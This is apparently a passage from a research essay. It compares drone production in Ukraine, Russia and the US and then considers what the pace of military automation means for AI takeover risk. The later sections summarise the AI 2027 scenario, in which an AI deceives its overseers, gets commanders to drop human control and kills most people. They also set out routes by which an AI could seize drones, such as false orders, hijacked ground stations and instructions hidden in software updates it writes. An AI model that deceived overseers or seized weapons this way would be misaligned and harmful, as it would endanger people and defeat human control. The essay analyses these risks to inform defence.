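| 2024 | 1.7 million | 2.2 million built |
| 2025 | Capacity only: 8 million | 4.5 million expected; 3 million FPV drones delivered |
| 2026 | | 7 million planned in January; 10 million expected in June |

In October 2026 the defense ministry announced that its purchasing agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, and that deliveries were almost 3.7 times as high. The headline *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) overstates the increase, because 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270 percent. It also refers to production, while the Ukrainian news site h.ua specifies that the ministry was describing deliveries of FPV drones. These ratios aren't enough to confirm the 10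 million, but they suggest that growth continued.

If output rises from *P₁* to *P₂* over a time *t*, then

*doubling time = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(P₂ ÷ P₁)*

The ministry's count rose from 415,030 to 1.7 million in 12 months, a factor of 4.1, which gives a doubling time of 5.9 months. The same calculation for 2022 to 2023 gives about six weeks, but mainly because the ministry counted so few drones in 2022. Growth then slowed. If Zelensky's forecast is right, output went from 2.2 million in 2024 to 10 million in 2026, doubling about every 11 months.

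### How Ukraine did it

Ukrainian forces had used drones since 2014, but the official channel supplied almost none in 2022, the first year of the full-scale invasion. War alone therefore did not produce these numbers. In March 2023 the government began a pilot scheme that simplified purchases from domestic manufacturers, and it made the simpler procedure permanent in December 2024.

Small firms quickly began making drones. OSW counts 41 new companies in Ukraine's aircraft industry in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024, and drones account for nearly all of the growth. Volunteers also assembled drones in home workshops, which are harder for Russia to bomb than large factories. According to OSW, Ukraine's 2025 budget set aside about $18.5 billion for Ukrainian-made drones, 37 times what Hicks had planned to spend on Replicator each year.

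In 2024 the Ukrainian government signed contracts for 1.6 million drones at a total of 114 billion hryvnias, or about $1,700 each. That average covers very different machines, but it is a third of the price per drone in Drone Dominance's first round.

Central buying provided most of Ukraine's drones in 2025, although accounts of the country's success often emphasise that front-line units buy their own. According to the Kyiv Independent, the defence ministry's purchasing agency supplied 2.4 million drones that year, mostly under direct contracts with manufacturers, while 200,000 came through DOT-Chain Defence, a digital marketplace that the ministry opened in the summer, where brigades order FPV drones from approved suppliers. Brigades' own orders probably mattered more for speed, since a brigade that finds one model useless against new jammers can order a different one.

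Ukraine also collects feedback through software. Its units record their hits on Russian drones in DELTA, a combat data system, and Brave1, a state innovation cluster, checks the videos. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine can then see how each interception worked and expand the methods that succeed, according to its *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026).

Fibre-optic drones show both the speed of this system and one of its mistakes. These drones, like Skycutter's Shrike, avoid jamming by trailing a cable. Ukraine had early models in 2023 but dropped the idea in favour of AI guidance. Russia brought its own versions to the front in the summer of 2024 and was using them in large numbers by early 2025. Ukraine tested new ones that March and delivered the first to its troops in April.

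Ukraine also accepts a failure rate that would get most peacetime programmes cancelled. OSW cites estimates that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to destroy the target. At $1,700 a drone, even an 80 percent failure rate means about $8,500 per target destroyed, far less than the price of one Switchblade 600. The army can tolerate that rate if the successful strikes stop targets such as tanks and replacement drones arrive quickly.

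The system has drawbacks. Ukraine's drone forces were operating more than 250 models by late 2025, which complicates training and repairs. New certification rules in December 2024 were meant to improve quality, but they slowed deliveries and created opportunities for bribery.

### Russia's copies of an Iranian drone

Russia concentrated its long-range drone production in a few large factories. The main one is at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan, about 600 miles east of Moscow. It makes the Geran-2, Russia's version of the Shahed-136, the drone that inspired the American LUCAS.

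Russia bought finished drones from Iran in 2022 under a $1.7 billion deal, then received hundreds more in pieces to reassemble, according to SAN's *Russia ramps up production on drones designed by Iran*. The Alabuga factory gradually replaced Iranian parts with its own. According to NDTV's *Russia Builds Shahed-136 Drones Independently, Tensions With Iran Rise*, the factory's chief executive boasted on Russian state television that aluminium bars come in and engines come out. Russian engineers started with a working design and customers who were using it every night.

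Alabuga's original plan closely matched Replicator's timetable. Leaked documents called for 6,000 drones by September 2025, a month after Hicks's deadline. Production started slowly. FDD's Long War Journal (2023) used serial numbers on wreckage to estimate at least 420 drones between early July and late October 2023, about 3.5 a day. By April 2024 the factory was making almost 20 per working day, twice the contract rate, and had supplied about 4,500, according to Iran Watch's *Alabuga Drone Plant*. The factory appears to have passed 6,000 well ahead of schedule.

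Euromaidan Press (2025) reports that upgrades also raised the production cost per drone, from the $48,000 Russia had predicted to about $80,000 by April 2024. Scharre had feared a similar cost increase for Replicator, but Russia kept increasing production anyway.

By October 2026, Russia was producing about 10,000 long-range drones a month, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, as reported in NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*. About 4,000 had jet engines and 2,000 were ordinary Geran-2s. The rest were decoys and reconnaissance drones, some made largely of plywood and foam to draw Ukrainian fire.

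Alabuga made 2,738 drones in 2023, an average of 228 a month. By October 2026, output of strike drones had risen to about 6,000 a month. Over the 39 months from the middle of 2023, output therefore doubled every 8.3 months on average (39 × 0.693 ÷ ln(6,000 ÷ 228)).

The estimate of jet-powered drones is the least reliable part of this sum. UNITED24 Media, which the Ukrainian government runs, gives 3,000 a month in *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* but only 2,000 in *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled*. With the lowest figure, the doubling time is about nine and a half months. Leaked documents from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, suggest a lower total. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that a planned carbon-fibre plant would provide bodies for 28,000 more drones a year, raising output by 78 percent. That implies existing production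 of about 36,000 a year, half of what Ukrainian intelligence estimates.

Launch counts can be used to check production estimates. Russia launched more than 100,000 drones at Ukraine in 2025, up from about 15,000 in the previous two years combined, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, found that about 60 percent of the drones launched in the last quarter of 2025 were strike drones. If that share held all year, Russia used around 5,000 strike drones a month, compared with the more than 5,500 that Ukrainian intelligence separately estimated Alabuga was producing. These figures depend heavily on Ukrainian reporting, and Ukraine has a reason to emphasise the threat when it asks for air defenses. But Ukraine also counted more than 35,000 hits on Shahed-type drones, each with a video, in less than ten months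 of 2026, so the Russian total must be large.

Most of these drones do not last long. Ukrainian intelligence estimated Russia's reserve of Gerans at about 6,200 in October 2026, roughly one month's production of strike drones.

A second Russian line, at Izhevsk, makes a similar drone called the Garpiya-A1, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Ramps Up Production of Shahed Drone Clones at New Izhevsk Facility*. Russia's factories still rely on foreign parts. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, argues that Russia could not maintain its pace of Shahed production without Chinese components (Ukrinform's *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components*). Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, examined 705 electronic components that support AI functions in Russian drones. Over half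 came from US-based companies and less than 9 percent from China, and most were ordinary commercial parts.

For smaller drones, Russia adopted a method closer to Ukraine's. Bondar writes that civilian engineers and volunteers built designs such as the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, in garages. The state paid for mass production once the designs had worked in combat. Private drone schools trained operators on new models and passed complaints back to the engineers.

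### China's factories and China's armed forces

Chinese companies supplied drones and parts for the war. Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 light drones from China in 2024, according to customs data that OSW analysed. Chinese factories made 98 percent of its imported drones weighing up to 7 kilograms and about 90 percent of the fibre-optic cable on its market. Drones built in Ukraine also contain Chinese motors, batteries and cameras. Many of these goods pass through third countries, so a Chinese ban on direct sales would have a limited effect. Poland's drone exports to Ukraine, for example, rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024.

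This trade shows that China has a very large commercial capacity, but not how many armed drones the People's Liberation Army has fielded. A factory that makes camera drones could presumably switch to simple FPV weapons fairly quickly, but those would be no better suited to crossing the Taiwan Strait than American ones. China's share of Ukraine's imports fell to 9.5 percent for drones over 25 kilograms, which probably reflects what Ukraine chose to buy in China more than what Chinese companies can build.

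Calculating a growth rate for China's military drones requires knowing how many its forces received in each of two different years. Export figures don't include those numbers, and counting all of China's commercial output as military capacity would greatly exaggerate its current strength.

### How much the drones do by themselves

The production totals run to millions of drones but do not separate remotely piloted ones from autonomous ones, so any exact figure for the autonomous share would be a guess. Most of the attack drones in Ukraine were probably remotely piloted, because the most common kind is the FPV drone, which a person normally steers by video. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) cites a former Ukrainian defense minister's estimate of drones' share of battlefield strikes. That estimate measures how far drones have replaced artillery and other weapons, though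 people still chose most of the targets.

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) found that AI mainly helped people process information, identify targets and navigate, while human operators kept control of lethal decisions. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own.

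Terminal guidance spread furthest. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* explains that engineers attach a module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, to an ordinary FPV drone. Once the pilot has picked a target, image-recognition software steers the drone through the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) quotes Bondar's estimate that such systems often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. If so, the same number of drones can hit at least four times as many targets.

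Sources differ on how common this was. Trench Art, a military newsletter, dates large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. OSW judged in October 2025 that the technology still needed work before wide deployment. The video was often too poor for the software to identify a target, and the software could not reliably steer toward a tank's weak spots. Both assessments could be right if units were using the modules widely before they worked well.

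Jamming does not always lead to more autonomy, since fibre-optic drones solve the same problem without any AI.

Long-range drones cannot trail a cable for hundreds of miles, so they depend more on navigation software. According to UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, by September 2026 AI helped drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their routes under jamming, but could not yet fully replace an operator. Some of the newer Shahed types carry both an AI computer and a radio link for live piloting, so nobody can tell from the outside how much of an attack the software controlled.

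A few Russian weapons seem to choose their own targets. Bondar reports that Ukrainian engineers found computers powerful enough to recognise objects in captured V2U drones, but no equipment for operator control. V2Us also flew in groups and apparently used visual markings to coordinate. She concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous drone in combat. This is compatible with her later paper with Mande, which held that nobody had fielded a drone able to plan and carry out a whole mission from a general goal, since that requires more than selecting a target.

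On 2 December 2026 Russia attacked Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator, using a computer that costs about $100. The Financial Times, as summarised by the Ukrainian site vlasti.net, quoted Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, as saying that when such a drone is jammed, its standard program keeps searching for a target until the fuel runs out, while another setting makes it strike anywhere. On 3 December a drone hit a shopping centre in Kyiv and killed at least four people. It isn't clear from these accounts whether software chose that building.

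Ground robots spread later. The Ukrainian ministry counted two in 2022, 200 in 2023 and 3,000 in 2024. The armed forces received nearly 15,000 in 2025. A later defense minister said this was three times the previous year's number, which would mean about 5,000 in 2024, so the two counts probably cover different purchases. The robots carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay mines and sometimes attack. Kostiuk and colleagues still considered them experimental in early 2026, because the robots were easy for drones to spot and often lost contact with their operators near the front.

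### War, peace and range

A quadcopter with a range of a few miles is much easier to build than a weapon for the Pacific, which is a good reason not to compare 10 million Ukrainian drones with Replicator's total. That difference explains less of the gap between these countries and the US when the machines being compared are similar.

| Type of drone | United States | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
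| Small attack drones | About 1,000 delivered a week, summer 2026 | About 58,000 FPV drones delivered a week, 2025 | No comparable figure |
| Long-range attack drones | At most about 30 a week sent to the Middle East, 2026 | About 2,100 launched a week, August 2026 | About 1,400 built a week, October 2026 |

The Ukrainian long-range figure of 300 a day comes from Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026), which describes it as production, but Kryzhanivska reports that Zelensky meant drones used against Russia. The difference does not change the comparison much, because Ukraine could not launch 300 a day for long without building or importing a similar number. Ukraine and Russia were outproducing the US dozens of times over in both long-range and small drones, so range alone cannot explain the gap.

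Replicator also bought boats and tried to make different companies' machines act as a swarm, and in these areas it differed less from the countries at war. Kostiuk and colleagues found that forces in Ukraine were using limited teaming between people and machines, but that problems with communications and reliability still ruled out large autonomous swarms. Kumar said swarming became much harder above about 30 drones, and four years of fighting had not solved that problem. Russia also needed about two and a half years to go from testing new jet-powered drones to making 3,000 a month, longer than Hicks had allowed for all of Replicator.

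War explains much of the rest of the difference. Ukraine has a front line of more than 1,200 kilometres and too few soldiers to hold it, so its forces use up drones as fast as they arrive. The US had no comparable use for them in 2024. If the Pentagon had bought 3 million FPV drones that year, most would have sat in warehouses until they were obsolete.

War also changes which failures people will accept. DIU paused a contract after two autonomous boats collided off California. Russia kept refining the V2U in combat even though, as Bondar notes, it had caused civilian casualties. Some of Russia's speed comes from a disregard for safety that the Pentagon would be wrong to copy. Ukraine's tolerance for drones that miss is easier to defend, because the usual alternative is to send a soldier.

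The American record supports this explanation up to a point. The Pentagon bought mine-resistant trucks quickly during the Iraq war, and it bought many more counter-drone systems once it was fighting Iran. But comparing the United States at peace with two countries at war can't show how much of Replicator's pace came from American institutions. The best comparison would be with another large military at peace, such as China's, but its deliveries aren't public.

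Even without a war to prompt it, the Pentagon could also get drones faster than it had under Replicator. It planned Drone Dominance before the war with Iran, and by choosing simpler machines it received 13,440 drones within six months of the first orders. Ukraine's armed forces received about that many FPV drones every two days in 2025.

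## What the pace of military automation implies for the risk of AI takeover

An AI system trying to take control from humans could seize armed machines that people had already built, or it could have new ones built. The pace of military automation matters mainly for what it could seize. The argument goes like this:

1. An advanced AI might have goals that conflict with those of its developers, and taking control might help it achieve them.
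2. To keep control against resistance, it would need physical force or people willing to act for it.
3. It could get force by seizing robotic weapons that militaries already owned. Alternatively, it could have machines built after AGI arrived, with AI doing the design and management and robots doing a growing share of the labour.
4. What it would gain by seizing existing weapons depends on how many there are when AGI arrives, and on how much they can do without people.
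5. The more slowly militaries automate, the fewer such weapons there will be, and the less an AI will gain by seizing them.

The pace of military automation before AGI does not limit what an AI could get built afterward. If the AI could get a much larger force within a year or two, slow automation beforehand would only delay it, although the delay might give people time to notice and respond.

Researchers disagree about whether an AI would seek control at all. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, says there are reasonable arguments for expecting AI takeover unless people make concerted efforts to prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a more guarded review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who in 2023 found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger was large or that there was none. On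 the forecasting site Metaculus, 168 people put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1 percent. That figure excludes takeovers that people survive, and forecasters who predicted extinction could not be scored if they were right.

### In *AI 2027*, control comes before the robots

Existing weapons play almost no part in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the US and China keep racing, and a misaligned AI called Agent-5 wins the trust of its developer and then of the American government. By December 2027 it could plausibly launch an open coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it sticks to lobbying and giving advice. *AI 2027* nevertheless describes that month as probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

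"AI 2027" describes a scenario in which an AI called Agent-5 gains influence over the military before it has a large robot workforce. In 2028 it convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and they put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The United States and China then create special economic zones where AI plans the factories and instructs the workers, and by the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. In mid-2030 the AI kills most people with biological weapons and uses drones only against the few survivors.

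Slow military automation before 2027 would have made little difference to this story, because Agent-5 gets its machines by advising people who have the authority to order them.

Lifland explained the reasoning in a podcast episode, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). An AI that escaped from its developer would lose access to most of the world's advanced chips, and people might band together against it. If it stayed, it could come to direct the company and then much of the government. It would then wait until it had an industrial base that could run without humans, because it would lose very little by waiting. Lifland also mentioned a scenario in which an AI releases a biological weapon early and gives vaccines only to countries that agree to help it. That AI would hardly need robots at first, since the surviving humans would do the work.

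Lifland admits that many details of these stories are individually unlikely. The stories are still useful for testing the argument because they show how far obedient humans could substitute for robotic force.

Weapons are only part of what an AI would need. A loitering munition cannot repair a power station or run a chip factory. General-purpose robots would matter more to an AI that wanted to survive without people, and there are very few of them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

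Existing weapons could matter most when Agent-5 decides against a coup because people could shut it down. An AI that already commanded a large autonomous force might be able to guard its data centres and power supply, and so could act openly sooner. Without such a force, it would have to deceive people for longer, with more chances of being caught. This is the best reason to think that slow military automation reduces the risk. The extra time helps only if somebody is looking for signs of deception and can act on them, and in the scenario the monitoring system has been subverted.

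### How quickly an AI could have machines built

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, based the estimate on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. If machines did all the work, growth would depend on how fast industries could supply one another with equipment and materials. An interview with Forethought presents annual doubling as the result even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. *AI 2027* uses a similar figure for its robot economy, partly because a car plant today makes about its own weight in vehicles in less than a year.

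Those estimates assume that the automated economy already exists, and starting one would be slower. Denain and Rivière point out that developers can copy software almost instantly, while each robot has to be built from parts in a factory. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best and more than two years in most Western countries, though a Western company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Suppliers of the precision gears that robots need in their joints make enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

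Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots exploded at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They assume that ordinary managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building other robots, so their numbers are probably too low for a world with AGI. But the first year or so would still go largely to building factories and making parts. During that time, most of the machines an AI could seize would be ones humans had built for their own purposes.

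### People who use AI to seize power

In an AI takeover, an AI seizes power to pursue its own goals. A general or a president could also use an obedient AI to seize power, but then the danger comes from the person giving the orders.

Military automation bears more directly on this second danger. Someone planning a coup normally needs many soldiers to go along with it, and soldiers can refuse. Autonomous weapons might obey whoever held the right credentials, and the plotter might already command them legally. If every drone still needs a crew, many more people can refuse. Slow automation therefore protects against human coups even if it does little to stop a system like Agent-5.

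A leader's use of AI to seize power could lead to an AI takeover. The leader would have to trust the AI with much of the work, and could not easily ask other people to check it, because they might object to the coup. If the AI turned out to have goals of its own, it would be in a good position to keep the power for itself.

### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts made in 2026 put AGI between a few years and several decades away. Forecasters on Metaculus expect the first general AI system in November 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, gives much later dates. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave forecasts by Kokotajlo and Lifland for an earlier milestone, the automated coder. This is an AI so useful that a leading developer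 would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. Brendan Halstead added his own forecast in the project's August update.

| Forecaster | Event | Central date | Other odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | |
| Halstead | Automated coder | | 60% by January 2030; 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus | First general AI | November 2030 | Range from March 2028 to October 2036 |
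| Surveyed experts | AGI | 2050 | 25% by 2039; 75% by 2065 |
| Surveyed superforecasters | AGI | 2047 | |

Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions. The survey question was when most of the panel would agree that a commercial AI could outperform strong professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The survey dates are also conditional on this happening before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. The August forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as technically feasible, so a government slowdown would make them too early.

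The AI Futures Project also judged in August that AI was advancing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, humans lose control at the end of 2027, about 32 months after its publication. At the slower pace, that would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. Drone Dominance's final suppliers may still be delivering drones then.

Forecasters can change their minds a lot. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's views implied a median of about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By November 2020, he gave even odds that the point of no return would come by 2030.

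### A small model of the fleet

A simple formula shows how much the AGI date and the rate of growth matter:

*fleet = starting fleet × 2^(years ÷ doubling time)*

The results are only illustrative. The starting fleet is 25,000 machines at the end of 2026, which is roughly the sum of the 11,000 uncrewed systems the US military had before Replicator and the 13,440 small attack drones delivered by August 2026. Many of the older machines are unarmed.

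The model uses a doubling time of 33 months for peacetime, which is Denain and Rivière's estimate for world production of all drones between 2022 and 2025. For wartime it uses 11 months, which is about the recent rate in Ukraine and within the 10 to 16 months that Denain and Rivière think possible for established types of robot after a sudden surge in demand. Both figures are for production, and a fleet grows at the same rate only if production has been growing steadily for some time and the military loses a constant share of its machines.

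| Growth | AGI at the end of 2030 | AGI at the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, doubling every 33 months | 69,000 | 311,000 |
| Wartime, doubling every 11 months | 515,000 | 48 million |

The two dates are near the middle and the late end of the Metaculus range. The survey's median of 2050 is too far away for the formula to be useful. The formula includes no limits on money, parts or demand, so at the wartime rate it would give nearly two trillion machines by then.

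Replicator's missed deadline has little effect in this model. If it set the whole fleet back by a year, the peacetime fleet would be about 22 percent smaller on any given date, whereas growing at the wartime rate instead of the peacetime rate would make the 2030 fleet more than seven times as large.

The peacetime row is also probably too low for the United States. If Drone Dominance kept receiving about 1,000 drones a week for four years, it would add about 208,000 machines, three times the 69,000 that the model predicts for 2030. The Army would use up some of them in training and others would become obsolete, but it would be hard to end up with only 69,000.

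Replicator was one small programme, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from it. Even the reduced sum that Senate appropriators proposed for its successor was several times Replicator's planned annual budget. Replicator's problems with boats and coordination software are better evidence about complicated systems than the total number it delivered is about cheap drones.

A war could change the pace of military automation within months, and might also change how much authority people give the machines. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that even wars between smaller powers make decision-makers more willing to give AI systems sensitive information and the power to issue commands, and to supervise them less. If that is right, a war would both add weapons and weaken human control over them. The paper acknowledges that AI could instead make institutions more robust.

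Even the wartime fleet would be small compared with what *AI 2027* describes being built later. The scenario's factories produce a million robots a month, so they would match the 515,000 machines of 2030 in about 16 days.

No source measures how many machines a takeover would need. The number would depend on who resisted, which communications the AI controlled and how many people followed its orders. An AI might need no weapons if governments voluntarily handed over authority, while even millions of drones might be of little use to it if each one still needed a crew.

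### What an AI could do with somebody else's drones

Before a stored drone can attack, someone has to unpack it, charge the battery, attach the explosive and carry it to within range. An AI that had openly turned against humans would find it hard to recruit people to do this. It could do better by sending false orders to crews who thought they came from their own commanders, but then it would be relying on deception rather than on a robotic army.

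Distance is another problem. Short-range drones spread across dozens of bases could do a lot of damage nearby, but they would need trucks or aircraft to gather in one place.

If an AI used up drones as fast as Ukraine's forces received first-person-view drones in 2025, about 58,000 a week, the whole wartime fleet of 2030 would last about nine weeks. The AI would then need factories, and people or robots to run them. Boats and reusable aircraft would last longer, but they need fuel and regular maintenance.

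Incompatible software also gives some protection, because an intruder who broke into one company's control system could not automatically command another company's drones. The Pentagon is trying to remove this incompatibility because it limits its own commanders too. A common control system would be more useful to both commanders and intruders, which is a reason to secure it carefully. Keeping the drones incompatible would make them less effective for the military as well.

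### The software-update objection

The strongest objection to counting machines is that software could change what they do much faster than factories could build more of them. If an AI could control 5 percent of a fleet without human help, and an update raised this to 50 percent, the force it could use would grow tenfold overnight. Growing the fleet itself tenfold would take about nine years at the model's peacetime rate, or three at the wartime rate.

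The percentages are invented, but the mechanism is realistic because engineers in Ukraine already add terminal guidance to ordinary drones. An AI might not even need to modify the drone. If it controlled the ground station, it could fly the drone over the human pilot's radio link, provided it could react quickly enough and nobody switched the station off.

A software update would do less for drones with weak processors or poor cameras, and it could not load explosives. It would also have to reach the drones, and company technicians had to update Replicator's in person. This was a nuisance for the military, but it would also slow down an AI trying to alter thousands of drones in secret.

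That obstacle will probably shrink, because American commanders have good reason to want updates as quick as Ukraine's. Fast updates help drones survive new jammers, but they also mean that one compromised update could reach many drones before anyone inspected it. Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. If drone makers do the same, a misaligned AI could hide instructions in the software they ask it to write, and it might not have to break in because they would install that software themselves.

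Because of this objection, the number of "autonomous systems" when AGI arrives is a poor measure of what an AI could seize. It would be more useful to know how many armed machines could operate without a crew after a software update, and who could install that update. Militaries do not publish this information.

### Would AI help militaries adopt faster?

In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz, who advised Hicks's team, proposed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some militaries adopt new ways of fighting sooner than others. Under this theory, adoption depends on how much money and organisational change an innovation requires. Innovations that are cheap and easy to fit into existing units spread widely, but even rich militaries may be slow to adopt those that require new careers, training and habits.

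Horowitz judges how well an organisation can change by how narrowly it defines its main task, how much it experiments, and how old it is. Older organisations tend to have more people whose careers depend on the existing way of doing things. His cases include aircraft carriers, which required a lot of money and difficult organisational change, so very few navies mastered them. Suicide bombing cost little, but some long-established militant groups never adopted it, while many newer ones did.

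Cheap drones put little strain on the Pentagon's budget but much more on its organisation. Many of Replicator's delays were organisational, as the services began planning for its drones late and the Army could not train enough operators. The theory also fits Ukraine, where many of the drone makers were new companies. But Ukraine was fighting for survival, so it is unclear how much of its speed came from having newer organisations. The theory also does not provide a number of years to use in the fleet model.

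AI could shorten some of the delays considerably. Staff could use it to compare weapons, draft requirements and find existing contracts. It could also follow every Pentagon programme as closely as Hicks followed Replicator and report whatever was stuck, but someone with authority would still have to settle the disputes it found.

It might also solve the coordination problems that Replicator's developers failed to solve. That would reduce the need for organisational change, because a military whose drones fly themselves has fewer pilots to recruit and train. The usable part of the fleet could then grow much faster in the last years before AGI than it did between 2023 and 2026, even if factories kept building drones at the same rate. The fleet model assumes steady growth, so it would not capture this increase.

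Some delays would be harder to remove. AI could write a budget request in an afternoon, but Congress could still pass the budget late. New Western factories would still take time to build. Engineers could run many more tests in simulation, but they would still have to put boats in the water to find out whether the steering worked.

Officials could also choose to drop some of the remaining safeguards. In the interview with Forethought, Binder discussed why competition makes it hard for any country to hold back while others grow faster. Generals worried about a rival's drones would feel similar pressure. An AI that sped up testing and review would let them keep those checks with less delay, but it could also persuade them that the checks were no longer necessary, as Agent-5 does with the American commanders in *AI 2027*.
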